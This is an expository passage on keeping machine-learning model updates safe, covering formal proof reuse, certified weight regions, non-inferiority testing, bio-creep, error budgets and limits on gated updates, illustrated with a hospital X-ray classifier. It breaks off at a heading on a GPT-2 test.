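A more modest aim is to keep a safety proof valid as the system it describes changes. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (Fulton and Platzer, 2019) does this for machines such as cars, where a program learns by trial and error which actions to take. The paper's "model" is a formal description of the system, not a neural network. It consists of equations for how the car and its surroundings move, a control program that limits the available actions, and a safety property. A proof shows that the control program keeps the property true.

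A verification-preserving model update takes a formula φ, which describes the model and its safety property, and a script that proves φ. It returns a new formula ψ and a new script that proves ψ. A theorem prover can run the new script, so a mistake in the update should make the proof fail.

Suppose a car approaches an obstacle at speed *v*, and its brakes can slow it at a rate *B*. It needs a distance of *v*²/(2*B*) to stop, so the proof relies on the gap always being larger than that. Engineers then measure *B* as 8 metres per second squared. An update replaces *B* with 8 in both the model and the proof, so at 20 metres per second the car must stay more than 25 metres away. The engineers later find that worn brakes may slow the car at only 80% of that rate. A second update adds this possible shortfall to the equations, changes the control program and repairs the proof, and the required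 gap at the same speed rises to 31.25 metres. If the engineers changed only the equations, the control program would still use the 25-metre rule and the proof would fail.

The formal definition requires a proof of ψ, but it doesn't require ψ to contain the same safety property as φ. An update could replace "never hits the obstacle" with "never exceeds 200 kilometres per hour" and still have a valid proof. Fulton and Platzer clearly intend the original property to be preserved, so a gate should compare the two properties as well as check the proof.

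While running, the car keeps several candidate models, takes only actions that all of them allow, and discards any model that conflicts with what it observes. Fulton and Platzer prove that the car stays safe if one of the candidates is accurate and the candidates not yet discarded always share at least one allowed action. They tested this on simulated cruise control in which the car's acceleration was wrong by an unknown factor. Across 1,000 training episodes, their method had no safety violations and avoided 204 more crashes than an earlier method.

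The proof covers the software around the learned component, as in the Simplex architecture. But it didn't strictly cover the simulation, because Fulton and Platzer translated the safety checks into Python by hand. The approach is also of little use for the X-ray classifier, because no equations describe which X-rays will arrive.

### Reusing the old network's proof

Proving something about the classifier itself means working with its weights. An example is the hospital's rule about changes of up to 2% in brightness. Verifiers usually handle such rules for networks built from ReLUs, simple units that pass on a positive input and replace a negative one with zero. A common method, branch and bound, works like this:

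1. The user specifies a region of inputs and an inequality that the outputs must satisfy. For one X-ray, the region is every version within the 2% limit, and the inequality is that the "urgent" score minus the "not urgent" score is at least zero.
2. The verifier calculates a lower bound on that difference, using an approximation for each ReLU whose input could be positive or negative. If the bound is at least zero, the rule holds.
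3. If the bound is negative, the verifier looks for an actual input that breaks the rule. If it finds one, the rule is false.
4. Otherwise, the approximation was too loose. The verifier picks a ReLU and considers two cases, one with a negative input and one without. It needs no approximation for that unit in either case, and it repeats the process for each case.

Splitting on *n* ReLUs produces a tree of up to 2ⁿ cases, so choosing good splits saves a lot of time.

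Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues (2023), in *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks*, observed that a slightly changed network usually needs similar splits. Their tool, IVAN, removes the splits that barely helped from the old network's tree, then starts from the trimmed tree's final cases and recalculates the bound for each with the new weights. Because these cases still cover the whole region, poor splits slow the verification without making the answer wrong. In a small example with four ReLUs, a new proof took nine bound calculations from scratch, five starting from the old tree's final cases and three starting from those of the trimmed tree.

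Most of the tests of IVAN rounded a network's weights to 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, which reduces the computing power needed to run it. Others changed every weight at random by up to 10%. The table shows how many times faster IVAN was than starting again, so a figure below 1 means IVAN was slower.

| Image classifier | Neurons | 16-bit rounding | 8-bit rounding | 10% random change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
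| Digits, fully connected | 512 | 4.43 | 2.02 | 0.87 |
| Digits, convolutional | 9,508 | 3.09 | 1.71 | 0.57 |
| Objects, convolutional | 4,852 | 2.52 | 1.78 | 0.69 |
| Objects, wider | 6,244 | 1.87 | 1.53 | 0.96 |
| Objects, deeper | 6,756 | 3.21 | 1.25 | 1.05 |

After rounding, the average speed-up was 2.4-fold for the image classifiers and 3.8-fold for 300-neuron aircraft collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7, a 43-fold speed-up.

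The last column matters for the hospital because the old tree will probably not help if the hospital retrains from new random starting weights each month. The March network may then have little in common with February's. Fine-tuning the February weights is more promising. Ugare and colleagues say that a 2% random change to every weight alters a network more than practical methods such as fine-tuning usually do, and IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times faster after such a change.

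For updates that change only the last layer, they also prove how large a change the old tree is guaranteed to handle. The old tree still works if the square root of the sum of the squared weight changes is no more than the margin in the old proof divided by the product of the size of the rule's coefficients and the largest signal that can reach the last layer. With a margin of 0.3, coefficients of size 1 and a signal of at most 10, the limit is 0.03.

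#### Other ways to reuse a proof

*MUC-G4* (2025) applies a similar idea to compressed networks. It extracts minimal unsat cores from the old proof. These are sets of conditions that cannot all hold together, but could if any one were removed. It then checks whether the same conditions still conflict in the compressed network and, if they do, can skip that part of the search.

Some methods reuse verification work only while the weights stay fixed. *Shared Certificates for Neural Network Verification* (Fischer, Sprecher and colleagues, 2021) shares parts of proofs between different questions about one network. Elsaleh and colleagues save combinations of ReLU states that the verifier has found to be impossible and reuse them when a later question covers a narrower region, which made verification up to 1.9 times faster. The hospital could use this method to find the largest brightness change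 that one candidate tolerates. But new weights might make an impossible combination possible, so the hospital can't simply reuse February's saved results in March.

Differential verification compares the two networks directly. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024) calculates bounds on the difference between their outputs over a region of inputs. If the February network satisfies a rule with a margin of 0.3 and the March output never differs by more than 0.2, the March network satisfies it too. The method can also prove top-1 equivalence, meaning that both networks give the highest score to the same label for every input in the region. This rules out negative flips there, but it also rules out corrections, so top-1 equivalence is a poor requirement for an update meant to make the classifier more accurate. It suits an update meant only to make the classifier faster.

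### Certifying a region of weights in advance

The methods for changed networks check a candidate after it has been trained. In *Provably Safe Model Updates*, Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025) instead start by calculating a region of weight settings that all meet a requirement. Any later update that stays inside the region also meets the requirement, whatever data or training method produced it.

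They call this region a locally invariant domain, a connected set *T* that contains the current weights θ. For every setting θ′ in *T*, the average of φ(θ′, *x*, *y*) over the population must be at most δ, where φ measures the error on input *x* with correct label *y* and δ is the largest average error allowed. For the hospital's sensitivity floor of 0.88, φ would be 1 for a missed urgent X-ray and 0 for a flagged one, and δ would be 0.12. A region containing only the current weights meets the definition but permits no change, so the aim is to find a large one.

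#### A small example

For example, a model might have two weights, *w* and *b*, and compute *f* = *wx* + *b*, where *x* is between 0 and 1. The rule is that *f* must be at most 1. Since *f* is a straight line, its largest value is at one end, either *b* or *w* + *b*. The rule therefore holds exactly when both are at most 1.

The incumbent has *w* = 0.5 and *b* = 0.2. Suppose each weight may move up or down by up to *r*. In the worst case both rise by *r*, and *w* + *b* becomes 0.7 + 2*r*. This is at most 1 if *r* is at most 0.15. The certified box therefore allows *w* from 0.35 to 0.65 and *b* from 0.05 to 0.35.

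Retraining now produces a proposed update of *w* = 0.8 and *b* = 0.1. These values are safe because *f* never exceeds 0.9, but 0.8 is outside the permitted range for *w*. Projecting the update onto the box moves each weight to its nearest permitted value, which gives *w* = 0.65 and *b* = 0.1.

| Weights (*w*, *b*) | Largest value of *f* | Follows the rule? | Inside the box? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incumbent (0.5, 0.2) | 0.70 | Yes | Yes |
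| Proposed update (0.8, 0.1) | 0.90 | Yes | No |
| Clipped update (0.65, 0.1) | 0.75 | Yes | Yes |
| Worst corner of the box (0.65, 0.35) | 1.00 | Yes | Yes |
| An unsafe update (0.8, 0.3) | 1.10 | No | No |

The box sets a separate limit for each weight, so it has to allow for *w* and *b* rising together. It excludes the proposed update because it can't account for *b* falling as *w* rises.

Clipping keeps the model safe but can make it less accurate. If the target output in the new data is 0.9 when *x* = 1, the clipped model gives 0.75. The clipped model is also untested, so a gate that clips an update should treat the result as a new candidate, with its own hash and its own tests.

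The proposed update is outside the box but may still be safe, so the gate doesn't have to clip it. The hospital could instead verify such candidates individually and immediately accept the safety evidence for those inside the box. Verifying a candidate takes one addition in this example, but could take a full branch-and-bound proof for a real network.

A box that allows *w* from 0.5 to 0.8 and *b* from 0.1 to 0.2 could also help, because it is safe at its worst corner and contains both the incumbent and the proposed update. But choosing it would require knowing roughly where the update would move the parameters.

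Another option is to recalculate the box after each update. Around (0.65, 0.1) the half-width is 0.125, so *w* can rise to 0.775, and the next box includes 0.8. The model reaches the proposed weights in three steps and never breaks the rule, because each new box must satisfy the original limit of 1.

#### Calculating the box for a network

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues use the same idea with many more weights:

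1. They give each weight a lower and an upper limit.
2. For each example, they calculate the lowest and highest values that every neuron could take while the weights stay within those limits. This is interval bound propagation, and it costs at most about four times as much as running the network once.
3. They assume the lowest possible score for the correct label and the highest possible score for every other label. The example counts as correct only if the correct label still wins, which gives a guaranteed minimum accuracy on the sample.
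4. An optimiser widens the limits, with a penalty when the guaranteed accuracy falls too low. It uses a smooth substitute for accuracy during the search, but the final certificate uses accuracy itself.
5. After training on new data, they clip the weights into the box. They can save several boxes and choose the nearest one or the one that works best on the new data.

In one example, boxes from early in the search allowed better performance on the next task than the largest boxes did. The optimiser seemed to enlarge the boxes mainly by widening the limits on weights that hardly affected the output, while leaving the important weights almost fixed.

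The certificate covers only a sample, so the hospital must add an allowance before applying it to future patients. For an error between 0 and 1, a sample of *N* cases and a failure probability β, the allowance is √(ln(1/β)/(2*N*)). With 1,000 urgent X-rays and 95% confidence, it is 0.039. Every setting in the box would therefore need a sensitivity of at least 0.919 on the sample to guarantee 0.88 for future patients, but the February classifier has only 0.90. Even a box containing only the February weights would need about 3,750 urgent X-rays to guarantee 0.88, though a tighter statistical bound would reduce this number. The calculation assumes that the X-rays are a random sample from the same population as future ones and were not used to construct the box.

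#### What the experiments found

In the first experiment, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues trained a small network with two convolutional layers and one dense layer to recognize handwritten digits, two at a time, and repeated this 100 times with different pairings. In the hardest version, the network had to choose among all the digits so far without knowing which pair a digit came from. Every method became less accurate as the tasks accumulated. The certified method was competitive with the others and also guaranteed a minimum accuracy. Keeping some old examples improved it considerably, because the researchers could then calculate new boxes around the latest weights.

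A test with only two tasks shows how restrictive a box can be. With an ordinary box, accuracy on the second task was 0.20. When the researchers used some data from the second task to decide which weights to leave free, accuracy rose to 0.73, averaged over 15 runs. Without such data, the best average was 0.39. The hospital could do something similar before a planned change, such as the arrival of a new scanner, if it already had some X-rays from the new machine, but it couldn't do this for a change it hadn't foreseen.

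In the tests with larger models, the guarantees covered updates to only a small part of each model. For photographs, the researchers used ResNet18, a standard image network, but updated only its final classifier after the first task. For hate speech, they trained one linear layer on fixed numerical representations of text from five language models. They could guarantee a useful minimum accuracy on the original collection of comments while that layer learned from five other collections, though accuracy on the new material was sometimes slightly lower. These guarantees don't cover changes to the language models themselves.

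Deep networks are difficult because the intervals widen at each layer. Small ranges for early weights can produce very wide ranges at the output, so the method may allow almost no change to the early layers. Computing time was less of a problem. A two-task run with the small digit network took 43 seconds, including about 13 to calculate the region, compared with 16 seconds for ordinary training. The hospital's most realistic use of the method would be to freeze most of the X-ray classifier and certify updates to its last layer.

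A related approach restricts the form of an update. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes a way for a supplier to prove that a fine-tuned model differs from a trusted one only in a permitted way, without revealing either model's weights. The permitted change might be limited in total size, in the number of weights changed or in rank, a measure of how complex the pattern of changes is. This would help a hospital that can't inspect a supplier's model. But a small change in the weights can still cause a harmful change in behaviour, so the hospital would also need evidence that every change of the permitted kind is safe.

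### Properties without a formula

All of these proofs begin with a precise formula, and nobody has a comparable one for honesty. Ugare and colleagues use linear inequalities on a network's outputs over a defined region of inputs, and Fulton and Platzer use conditions on quantities such as position and speed.

The hospital's assistant might be defined as honest if it never asserts what it represents as false. Turning that into a formula would require identifying what the assistant represents as false from its weights and internal activity, and there is no agreed way to do this. Requiring that it never say anything false would not work either, because whether "there is no fracture" is true depends on the patient's bone, which is not part of the network. That would also be the wrong property, because an assistant can repeat an error from a patient's record without being dishonest, and it can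 mislead by leaving something out even if everything it says is true.

The inputs are also hard to define. There is no clear mathematical region for "every way a nurse might ask about this X-ray," as there is for "every version of this X-ray within 2% brightness."

A developer could choose a measurable substitute, such as accuracy on 5,000 labelled questions or the score from a lie detector trained on the model's internal activity. A proof might then show that an update keeps the substitute above some minimum. The assistant could still become more misleading on other questions or in ways the detector misses. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues present their framework as a way to preserve alignment, meaning roughly that a model behaves as its developers intend, but in their experiments they certified accuracy on labelled examples. The hospital therefore has to rely on tests to check what the assistant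 says.

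## Accepting updates on test evidence without gradual decline

Test evidence always leaves some chance of error, because a classifier can do better on a sample of X-rays than it will on later ones. For a single update, the hospital could choose a sample large enough to make that chance small. But when a gate checks an update every month for years, the small losses it allows each time can add up, and so does the small chance that each test will pass a bad candidate. Statisticians met both problems in drug trials, and research on update gates draws heavily on their work.

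### Showing that a candidate is no worse

A test can show that any loss in performance between two classifiers is smaller than the non-inferiority margin, though it can't show that they are exactly equally good. Drug companies run such trials when a new drug is cheaper or easier to take, so doctors might prefer it even if it worked slightly less well.

The test begins by assuming that the candidate is worse by at least the margin, and the candidate passes only if the data make that assumption implausible. Suppose the hospital runs the February and March classifiers on 200 urgent X-rays, and March repairs 10 cases and breaks 6. Sensitivity has risen by 2 percentage points, but with so few X-rays the true change could plausibly be a loss of up to 1.3 points (the lower limit of a one-sided 95% confidence interval). March passes with a margin of 5 points, although the hospital can't yet claim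 that it is better. With 1,000 X-rays and the same proportions, the lower limit is a gain of 0.5 points, so March passes and the hospital can also claim that it is better.

A smaller margin requires much more data. If two classifiers are equally good but disagree on 8% of urgent X-rays, the hospital needs about 200 urgent X-rays for an 80% chance of passing with a margin of 5 points, and about 4,900 with a margin of 1 point. A 5-point margin in sensitivity allows up to 50 more missed findings per 1,000 urgent X-rays, so doctors should set the margin, and do so before anyone sees the results.

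Most systems have more than one measure. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, define when a candidate is acceptable relative to a reference version. Write *m*ₖ for a version's true performance on measure *k*, and εₖ for the margin on that measure. The candidate is acceptable if

- *m*ₖ(candidate) ≥ *m*ₖ(reference) − εₖ for every measure, and
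- *m*ₖ(candidate) > *m*ₖ(reference) for at least one measure.

If the margins are 0.05 and the reference has 0.90 sensitivity and 0.85 specificity, a candidate with 0.93 and 0.83 is acceptable. A candidate with 0.89 and 0.84 is not, because it is worse on both measures. A candidate with 0.96 and 0.78 is also unacceptable, because its specificity is 0.07 lower than the reference's, which exceeds the margin. It may still be a better classifier with a badly placed cutoff, in which case the developer can move the cutoff and resubmit it.

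### Bio-creep

Bio-creep is gradual decline through a series of updates, each acceptably close to the one before. Suppose each update to the triage classifier loses 0.025 on one measure and gains 0.0125 on the other, and the measure that loses alternates from one update to the next. If the margins are 0.05, every update is acceptable relative to its predecessor.

| Updates so far | Sensitivity | Specificity |
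|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9000 | 0.8500 |
| 1 | 0.8750 | 0.8625 |
| 2 | 0.8875 | 0.8375 |
| 3 | 0.8625 | 0.8500 |
| 4 | 0.8750 | 0.8250 |
| 10 | 0.8375 | 0.7875 |
| 20 | 0.7750 | 0.7250 |

Every pair of updates worsens both measures by 0.0125. After 20 updates, the classifier misses 225 of every 1,000 urgent X-rays, up from 100 at the start, and raises more false alarms.

Gradual decline can happen without bad faith. Feng and colleagues suggest that a manufacturer might drop some inputs to make its software simpler or cheaper, or might repeatedly fit its training data too closely. Whether the gate stops the decline depends on which reference version it compares each update against.

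- If the gate approves everything, nothing stops the decline.
- If it compares each candidate with the last accepted version, it accepts all 20 updates.
- If it compares each candidate with the first version, it rejects the second update, which is worse than the original on both measures. But suppose the classifier had first improved to 0.95 on both. This gate would then let it fall almost all the way back.
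- If it compares each candidate with every version accepted so far, it stops both kinds of decline.

The hospital's floor of 0.88 for sensitivity would also rule out the first update in the table. Like comparing with the first version, a floor does not protect later gains.

A candidate can be compared with every earlier version without making each test stricter. Feng and colleagues do this with a method called gate-keeping, which compares the candidate with the oldest accepted version first, then the next oldest, and stops at the first failure. To be wrongly approved, the candidate must pass the test against the first version in this sequence to which it is an unacceptable successor. The chance of that is at most the error level of one test, however many versions follow.

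#### The simulations

Feng and colleagues compare policies by their bad approval count, which is the expected number of bad approvals within a recent window of time. An approval is bad if the new version is unacceptable relative to any version approved earlier. They simulated each policy 50 times, with margins of 0.05 on sensitivity and specificity. One simulation used the pattern of decline above for 200 steps. Another ran for 100 steps, with proposals that improved for the first 15 steps and then alternately worsened and improved.

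| Policy | Steady decline: updates accepted | Steady decline: final sensitivity | Mixed proposals: updates accepted | Mixed proposals: final sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | 0.788 | 0 | 0.697 |
| Approve everything | omitted | omitted | 98 | 0.711 |
| Compare with last accepted | 8.9 | 0.715 | 2.7 | 0.801 |
| Compare with first | 1.2 | 0.779 | 42.4 | 0.749 |
| Compare with all accepted | 1.0 | 0.778 | 1.9 | 0.799 |

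The first simulation leaves out the approve-everything policy because it always ends with a useless classifier. Comparing updates with the last version did badly in the first simulation but well in the second, and comparing them with the first version did badly in the second. Only comparing them with every accepted version did well in both. That policy made no bad approvals in either simulation, while comparing with the first version led to as many as 6.3 when proposals were mixed.

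This protection delays improvement. In a third simulation, the developer retrained one model on a growing dataset. All the updating policies ended with a sensitivity of 0.95 or 0.96, but average sensitivity over the simulation was 0.825 when the gate compared each proposed update with all accepted versions and 0.922 when it approved every update. The simulation probably understates the benefit of caution, because nearly all the proposed updates were good.

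### Error budgets

Repeated testing remains a problem even with the right reference. If 100 bad candidates each have an independent 5% chance of passing, the chance that all of them fail is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 0.6%, so the gate has a 99.4% chance of accepting at least one.

An error budget sets the total risk in advance and divides it among the tests. The chance of at least one error is at most the sum of the individual chances, even if the tests are dependent. One hundred tests at a level of 0.0005 therefore have a combined risk of at most 0.05. If the number of updates is unknown, the *k*th test can use a level of 0.05/(*k*(*k* + 1)). The first three levels are 0.025, 0.0083 and 0.0042, and the infinite series sums to 0.05.

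The later tests are very strict, with a significance level of 0.00045 for the tenth and 0.000005 for the hundredth. A good candidate therefore needs more data to have the same chance of passing. Suppose a candidate is truly 2 percentage points more sensitive than the incumbent, and the two disagree on 8% of urgent X-rays. For an 80% chance of showing that the candidate is better, the hospital needs about 1,200 urgent X-rays at a level of 0.05, 3,400 at 0.0005 and 5,500 at 0.000005. A 10,000-fold drop in the level thus requires only four to five times as much data.

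If the amount of data can't grow, good candidates eventually stop passing, which statisticians call alpha-death. Feng and colleagues avoid this by applying the budget only to a recent window. Their gate uses part of its budget when it starts testing a candidate and recovers it once that test leaves the window. In the simulations, the budget was 0.2 bad approvals per window of 15 steps. This guarantee is much weaker than that of a lifetime budget, because over 150 updates, or about ten windows, it would allow an average of two bad approvals.

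Feng and colleagues also describe a gate that receives extra budget whenever it finds a new benchmark, which is an approved version proved strictly better than the previous benchmark. They reward new benchmarks rather than ordinary approvals because a developer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two versions, one slightly better on sensitivity and the other on specificity, each acceptable relative to the other. The extra budget made little difference. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity was 0.757 with it and 0.753 without. To maintain control indefinitely, they suggest that human experts carry out a full analysis every couple of years, with the automatic gate approving updates in between.

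### The Statistical Gödel Machine

*SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) applies a lifetime budget to systems that modify themselves. Its Statistical Gödel Machine, like the Gödel machine, requires every change to be an improvement, but it accepts statistical evidence instead of a proof. It has no non-inferiority margin, so a candidate exactly as good as the incumbent counts as bad. This rules out bio-creep except through errors in the tests.

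In outline, the procedure in the 2026 revision is:

1. A proposer suggests a candidate, based on the incumbent and the record of earlier attempts.
2. A short screening test discards unpromising candidates.
3. The gate freezes a promising candidate and gives it a share of the error budget.
4. The candidate and the incumbent face the same fresh cases. If the candidate proves better at its assigned level, it becomes the incumbent.
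5. If it fails, the incumbent stays, and the gate doesn't get that share of the budget back.

One of the tests works like a series of bets. The gate starts with a stake of 1, which it multiplies by 1.2 for each case that only the candidate gets right and by 0.8 for each case that only the incumbent gets right. If the candidate is no better than the incumbent, the stake doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5%. The gate can therefore check the stake after every case and accept the candidate as soon as the stake reaches 20, while keeping the risk of wrongly accepting a candidate that is no better within that 5%.

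Being able to stop early means that the test requires stronger evidence to accept an update. The March classifier repaired 50 cases and broke 30, for a final stake of about 11, which would not be enough to pass. An ordinary paired test with a fixed sample would have passed it at the 5% level. Another 1,000 X-rays with the same proportions of repaired and broken cases would raise the stake to about 127.

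Under the rule in the 2025 version, the stake carries over from one candidate to the next, so an excellent candidate could leave it far above the threshold and a worse successor could then pass. In the revised version's simulations, the stake resets to 1 for each candidate.

If every test is valid and their significance levels add up to δ, the chance of ever accepting an update that isn't an improvement is at most δ, even when the proposer learns from earlier results. This guarantee applies only to the chosen measure, and Wu and colleagues note that it can't repair a badly chosen objective or contaminated test data. It also doesn't limit how much damage a bad update does.

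#### What the experiments found

The headline result in 2025 was a gain of 5.5 percentage points on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 categories. The revision explains that this figure used a different baseline, and that the gain over a properly matched baseline was 1.5 points. It also no longer counts two other acceptances as certified, because their reported confidence bounds did not support an improvement. The newer experiments are therefore better evidence.

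In one experiment, the system chose settings for calculating integrals on 36 known problems. Wu and colleagues ran 2,000 series of updates. When the gate used only the short screening test, 76.5% of the series included a harmful update. With the full procedure, none did, and the final success rate rose from 75.8% to 77.7%, but the procedure needed about nine times as many evaluations as screening alone. With a stricter accuracy standard for the integrals, screening alone made no errors, and the full procedure reached the same result with three times as many evaluations.

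Comparison with a gate that runs the same confirmation test at the 5% level every time isolates the effect of the budget. Wu and colleagues simulated 2,000 series of 40 proposals for each of several settings. The gains in the table are on an artificial scale, and smaller gains of 0.05 also occurred in both settings.

| | Largest gain 0.25: error budget | Largest gain 0.25: 5% each time | Largest gain 0.10: error budget | Largest gain 0.10: 5% each time |
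|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series with a non-improving update | 0.15% | 3.95% | 0.15% | 3.95% |
| Improvements accepted per series | 5.03 | 5.36 | 0.32 | 1.30 |
| Paired observations per series | 7,135 | 5,960 | 6,737 | 6,524 |

When gains were small, the budget blocked three-quarters of the improvements that the simpler gate accepted. Nearly all of the errors it prevented were acceptances of updates with no effect, and even the simpler gate accepted a harmful update in at most 1 of 2,000 series. In these simulations, the budget's protection did not justify the lost improvements, though the budget would be more useful over thousands of proposals or where one harmful update could do serious harm.

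The missed improvements had more than one cause. Each confirmation test could use at most 512 observations. For a true gain of 0.10, the chance of passing fell from 28.7% at the 5% level to 4.6% at the level for a tenth confirmation. Wu and colleagues calculated that no test with the same level and cap could have more than a 14.6% chance of passing. A better test would recover some of the improvements, but detecting most of them required more data.

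They also ran the procedure on a real image classifier. The first candidate was right on 3,941 test draws that its parent got wrong, and wrong on 954 that its parent got right, so the gate accepted it. The second candidate started from the accepted version and gained 0.4 points during development. In the confirmation test, however, 401 draws favoured it and 405 favoured the accepted version, so the gate rejected it. On separate images not used in either decision, the rejected candidate was only 0.04 points ahead. The run shows that the procedure works in practice, but two decisions are too few to show whether it controls errors over a long series.

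### When the patients change

All these calculations assume that future patients resemble the ones in the tests. Feng and colleagues simulated what happens when they don't. In the worst case, the ranking of the versions kept changing, so a candidate could look better during its test and do worse afterwards. The policy of comparing each candidate with all accepted versions ended with a sensitivity of 0.633, while never updating ended with 0.773.

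*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) proposes a gate that learns how cautious to be. It also lets the system abstain for a fixed penalty. For the hospital, abstaining might mean leaving an X-ray in its place in order of arrival for a radiologist to read.

1. Several approval strategies run side by side. One always abstains, another approves each new version at once, and others use statistical tests or give more weight to versions that have done well recently.
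2. Every strategy starts with the same weight.
3. After each batch of labelled cases, the gate multiplies each strategy's weight by *e* raised to the power −λ × loss, where λ sets the speed of learning. It then rescales the weights so that they add up to 1.
4. The system uses a weighted mixture of the versions that the strategies favour, and abstains some of the time.

With two equally weighted strategies, losses of 0.1 and 0.3, and λ = 1.6, the weights become 0.58 and 0.42 after one batch.

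Feng derives a bound on the average loss, which the designer can use to keep that average below the loss assigned to abstaining plus a chosen margin. The bound holds whatever the developer proposes, as long as the population never shifts by more than a known amount between batches. Feng measures the shift by the largest change it could cause in any possible model's average loss.

In four simulations, each fixed strategy did well in some settings and badly in others. Repeated statistical tests worked when the population was stable but failed when it shifted just after each approval. A version of the learning gate with 12 strategies matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four simulations.

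Feng also tested the method on a model that predicted deaths in hospital, using intensive-care records from a Boston hospital from 2009 to 2019. When the model was never updated, its loss rose from 0.08 to 0.10 over the decade. The learning gate kept the average loss near 0.08, while immediately approving every quarterly update lowered it to 0.075. Approving every update was the best policy on those records, but nobody could have known that in advance, and the learning gate moved steadily towards that policy.

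The main difficulty is that someone must choose the bound on population shifts before seeing them. A new scanner could easily cause a shift that exceeds it. A guarantee about the average also allows a very bad month, and in the simulations the margin was 60% of the penalty for abstaining. The method is also hard to combine with the hospital's gate, because the mixture's weights change after every batch, and each new mixture is an update that no one has tested as a frozen candidate.

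### Is there a ceiling on safe updates?

Scrivens, in a single-author preprint from March 2026, argues that no gate based on test-like evidence can stay safe and keep accepting updates forever. The argument asks a gate to meet two conditions. If δₙ is the false acceptance rate at the *n*th update and TPRₙ is the true acceptance rate, then

- the sum of all δₙ must be finite, so the total risk is bounded, and
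- the sum of all TPRₙ must be infinite, so the gate never effectively stops accepting good updates.

"Good" here means safe. Scrivens calls the accepted updates improvements, but a safe update need not make the system any better.

The proof assumes that, whatever the gate measures about a candidate, any set of measurements that occurs among safe candidates also occurs among unsafe ones.

1. The false and true acceptance rates are the shares of unsafe and safe candidates, respectively, whose measurements fall in the gate's acceptance region.
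2. For each measurement, calculate how many times more common it is among safe candidates than among unsafe ones. The average of this ratio over the unsafe candidates, with rejected ones counted as zero, equals the true acceptance rate.
3. Hölder's inequality, a standard limit on the average of a product, then gives TPRₙ ≤ *C* × δₙ^β. The constant *C* depends on how different the two groups are, and β is between 0 and 1.
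4. If δₙ shrinks like 1/*n*ᵖ with *p* greater than 1, TPRₙ must shrink at least as fast as 1/*n*^(*p*β). When the two groups aren't too different, β can be close enough to 1 to make *p*β greater than 1 as well, and then the sum of TPRₙ is finite.

For example, suppose the gate's measurements follow two bell curves whose separation, the distance between their centres, is one standard deviation. Then *C* = 2.72 and β = 2/3 are valid constants. If the false acceptance rate is 0.05/*n*², the true acceptance rate is at most 0.37/*n*^(4/3). These limits add up to 1.3, so the gate would accept at most 1.3 candidates on average, even if every candidate in an endless series were safe.

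The theorem doesn't cover error levels that shrink more slowly than this, such as 1/(*n* ln² *n*). For those, Scrivens relies on a separate formula for a limited number of updates. With *N* updates, total risk *B* and separation Δ, the largest expected number of safe updates that the gate can accept is

*U* = *N* × Φ(Φ⁻¹(*B*/*N*) + Δ),

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. It assumes that every candidate is safe and shares the risk equally, which is the best way to divide it.

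If a total risk of 1 is split equally across a million updates, each test has a level of one in a million. With a separation of 1, the gate accepts a safe update with probability Φ(Φ⁻¹(10⁻⁶) + 1) = Φ(−4.753 + 1) = Φ(−3.753) ≈ 0.0000872, or about 87 of every million safe updates.

| Updates | Most safe updates accepted |
|---|---|
| 100 | 9.2 |
| 1,000 | 18.3 |
| 10,000 | 32.7 |
| 100,000 | 54.8 |
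| 1,000,000 | 87.2 |

A total risk of 1 is already a lenient budget. If all million candidates were unsafe and the tests were independent, there would be a 63% chance of accepting at least one. With a total risk of 0.05 over 100 updates, the ceiling is only 1.1.

#### What changes with more data

The arithmetic is right, but the formula fixes the separation at 1 regardless of the number of updates. In a test on fresh cases, separation grows with the square root of the sample size. Half of all safe updates pass when the separation reaches 4.75, which takes about 23 times as much data per test. The same million updates then yield 500,000 acceptances instead of 87. Going from a million updates to a trillion would only require about twice that much data per test.

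The same holds for the hospital's numbers. Suppose the hospital tests 100 candidates with a total risk of 0.05, counting a candidate as bad if it is no better than its incumbent. Each candidate is truly 2 points more sensitive than its incumbent and disagrees with it on 8% of urgent X-rays.

| Fresh urgent X-rays per test | Separation | Good updates accepted, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1.0 | 1 |
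| 1,000 | 2.2 | 15 |
| 2,000 | 3.2 | 45 |
| 4,000 | 4.5 | 88 |

If the hospital collects 1,000 urgent X-rays a month, it might do better to update less often. With a test every four months, it would judge only 25 candidates on the same total of 100,000 X-rays, but it would accept about 24 of them. A candidate with four months of new training data would probably also be a bigger improvement.

A gate can meet both of Scrivens's conditions if the sample size grows roughly with the logarithm of the number of updates and good candidates stay better by at least a fixed amount. This is compatible with a proof by Wu and colleagues that a gate with a fixed budget eventually stops accepting updates if the evidence from any one attempt can favour a candidate only up to a fixed limit. For tests capped at 512 observations, their upper limit on the number of acceptances is far too large to help predict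 when a real gate would stop.

More data isn't always a realistic remedy. Improvements usually shrink as a system matures, and detecting one half as large takes four times as much data. The X-rays must also be fresh, because candidates can overfit a test set that the hospital reuses. Some gates use a summary of the candidate's weights instead of its behaviour on new cases. Measuring the same weights again adds no information, so the ceiling does apply to those gates. Scrivens reports separations of only 0.059 to 0.091 for gates on three physical control systems.

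### The ball verifier

Scrivens's own solution resembles the certified boxes of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues, but the permitted region is a ball around the weights of a version already known to be safe. The gate needs a safety margin *m*, the distance between that version's behaviour and the nearest unsafe behaviour, and a Lipschitz constant *L*, which limits how much the behaviour can change per unit of change in the weights. The ball has radius *r* = *m*/*L*, so inside it the behaviour changes by less than *m* and remains safe.

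This gate is sound if the values of *m* and *L* are correct, and checking a candidate takes a single distance calculation. Scrivens assumes that half of the candidates fall inside the ball, and so credits the gate with 500,000 acceptances in a million updates.

#### The test on GPT-2

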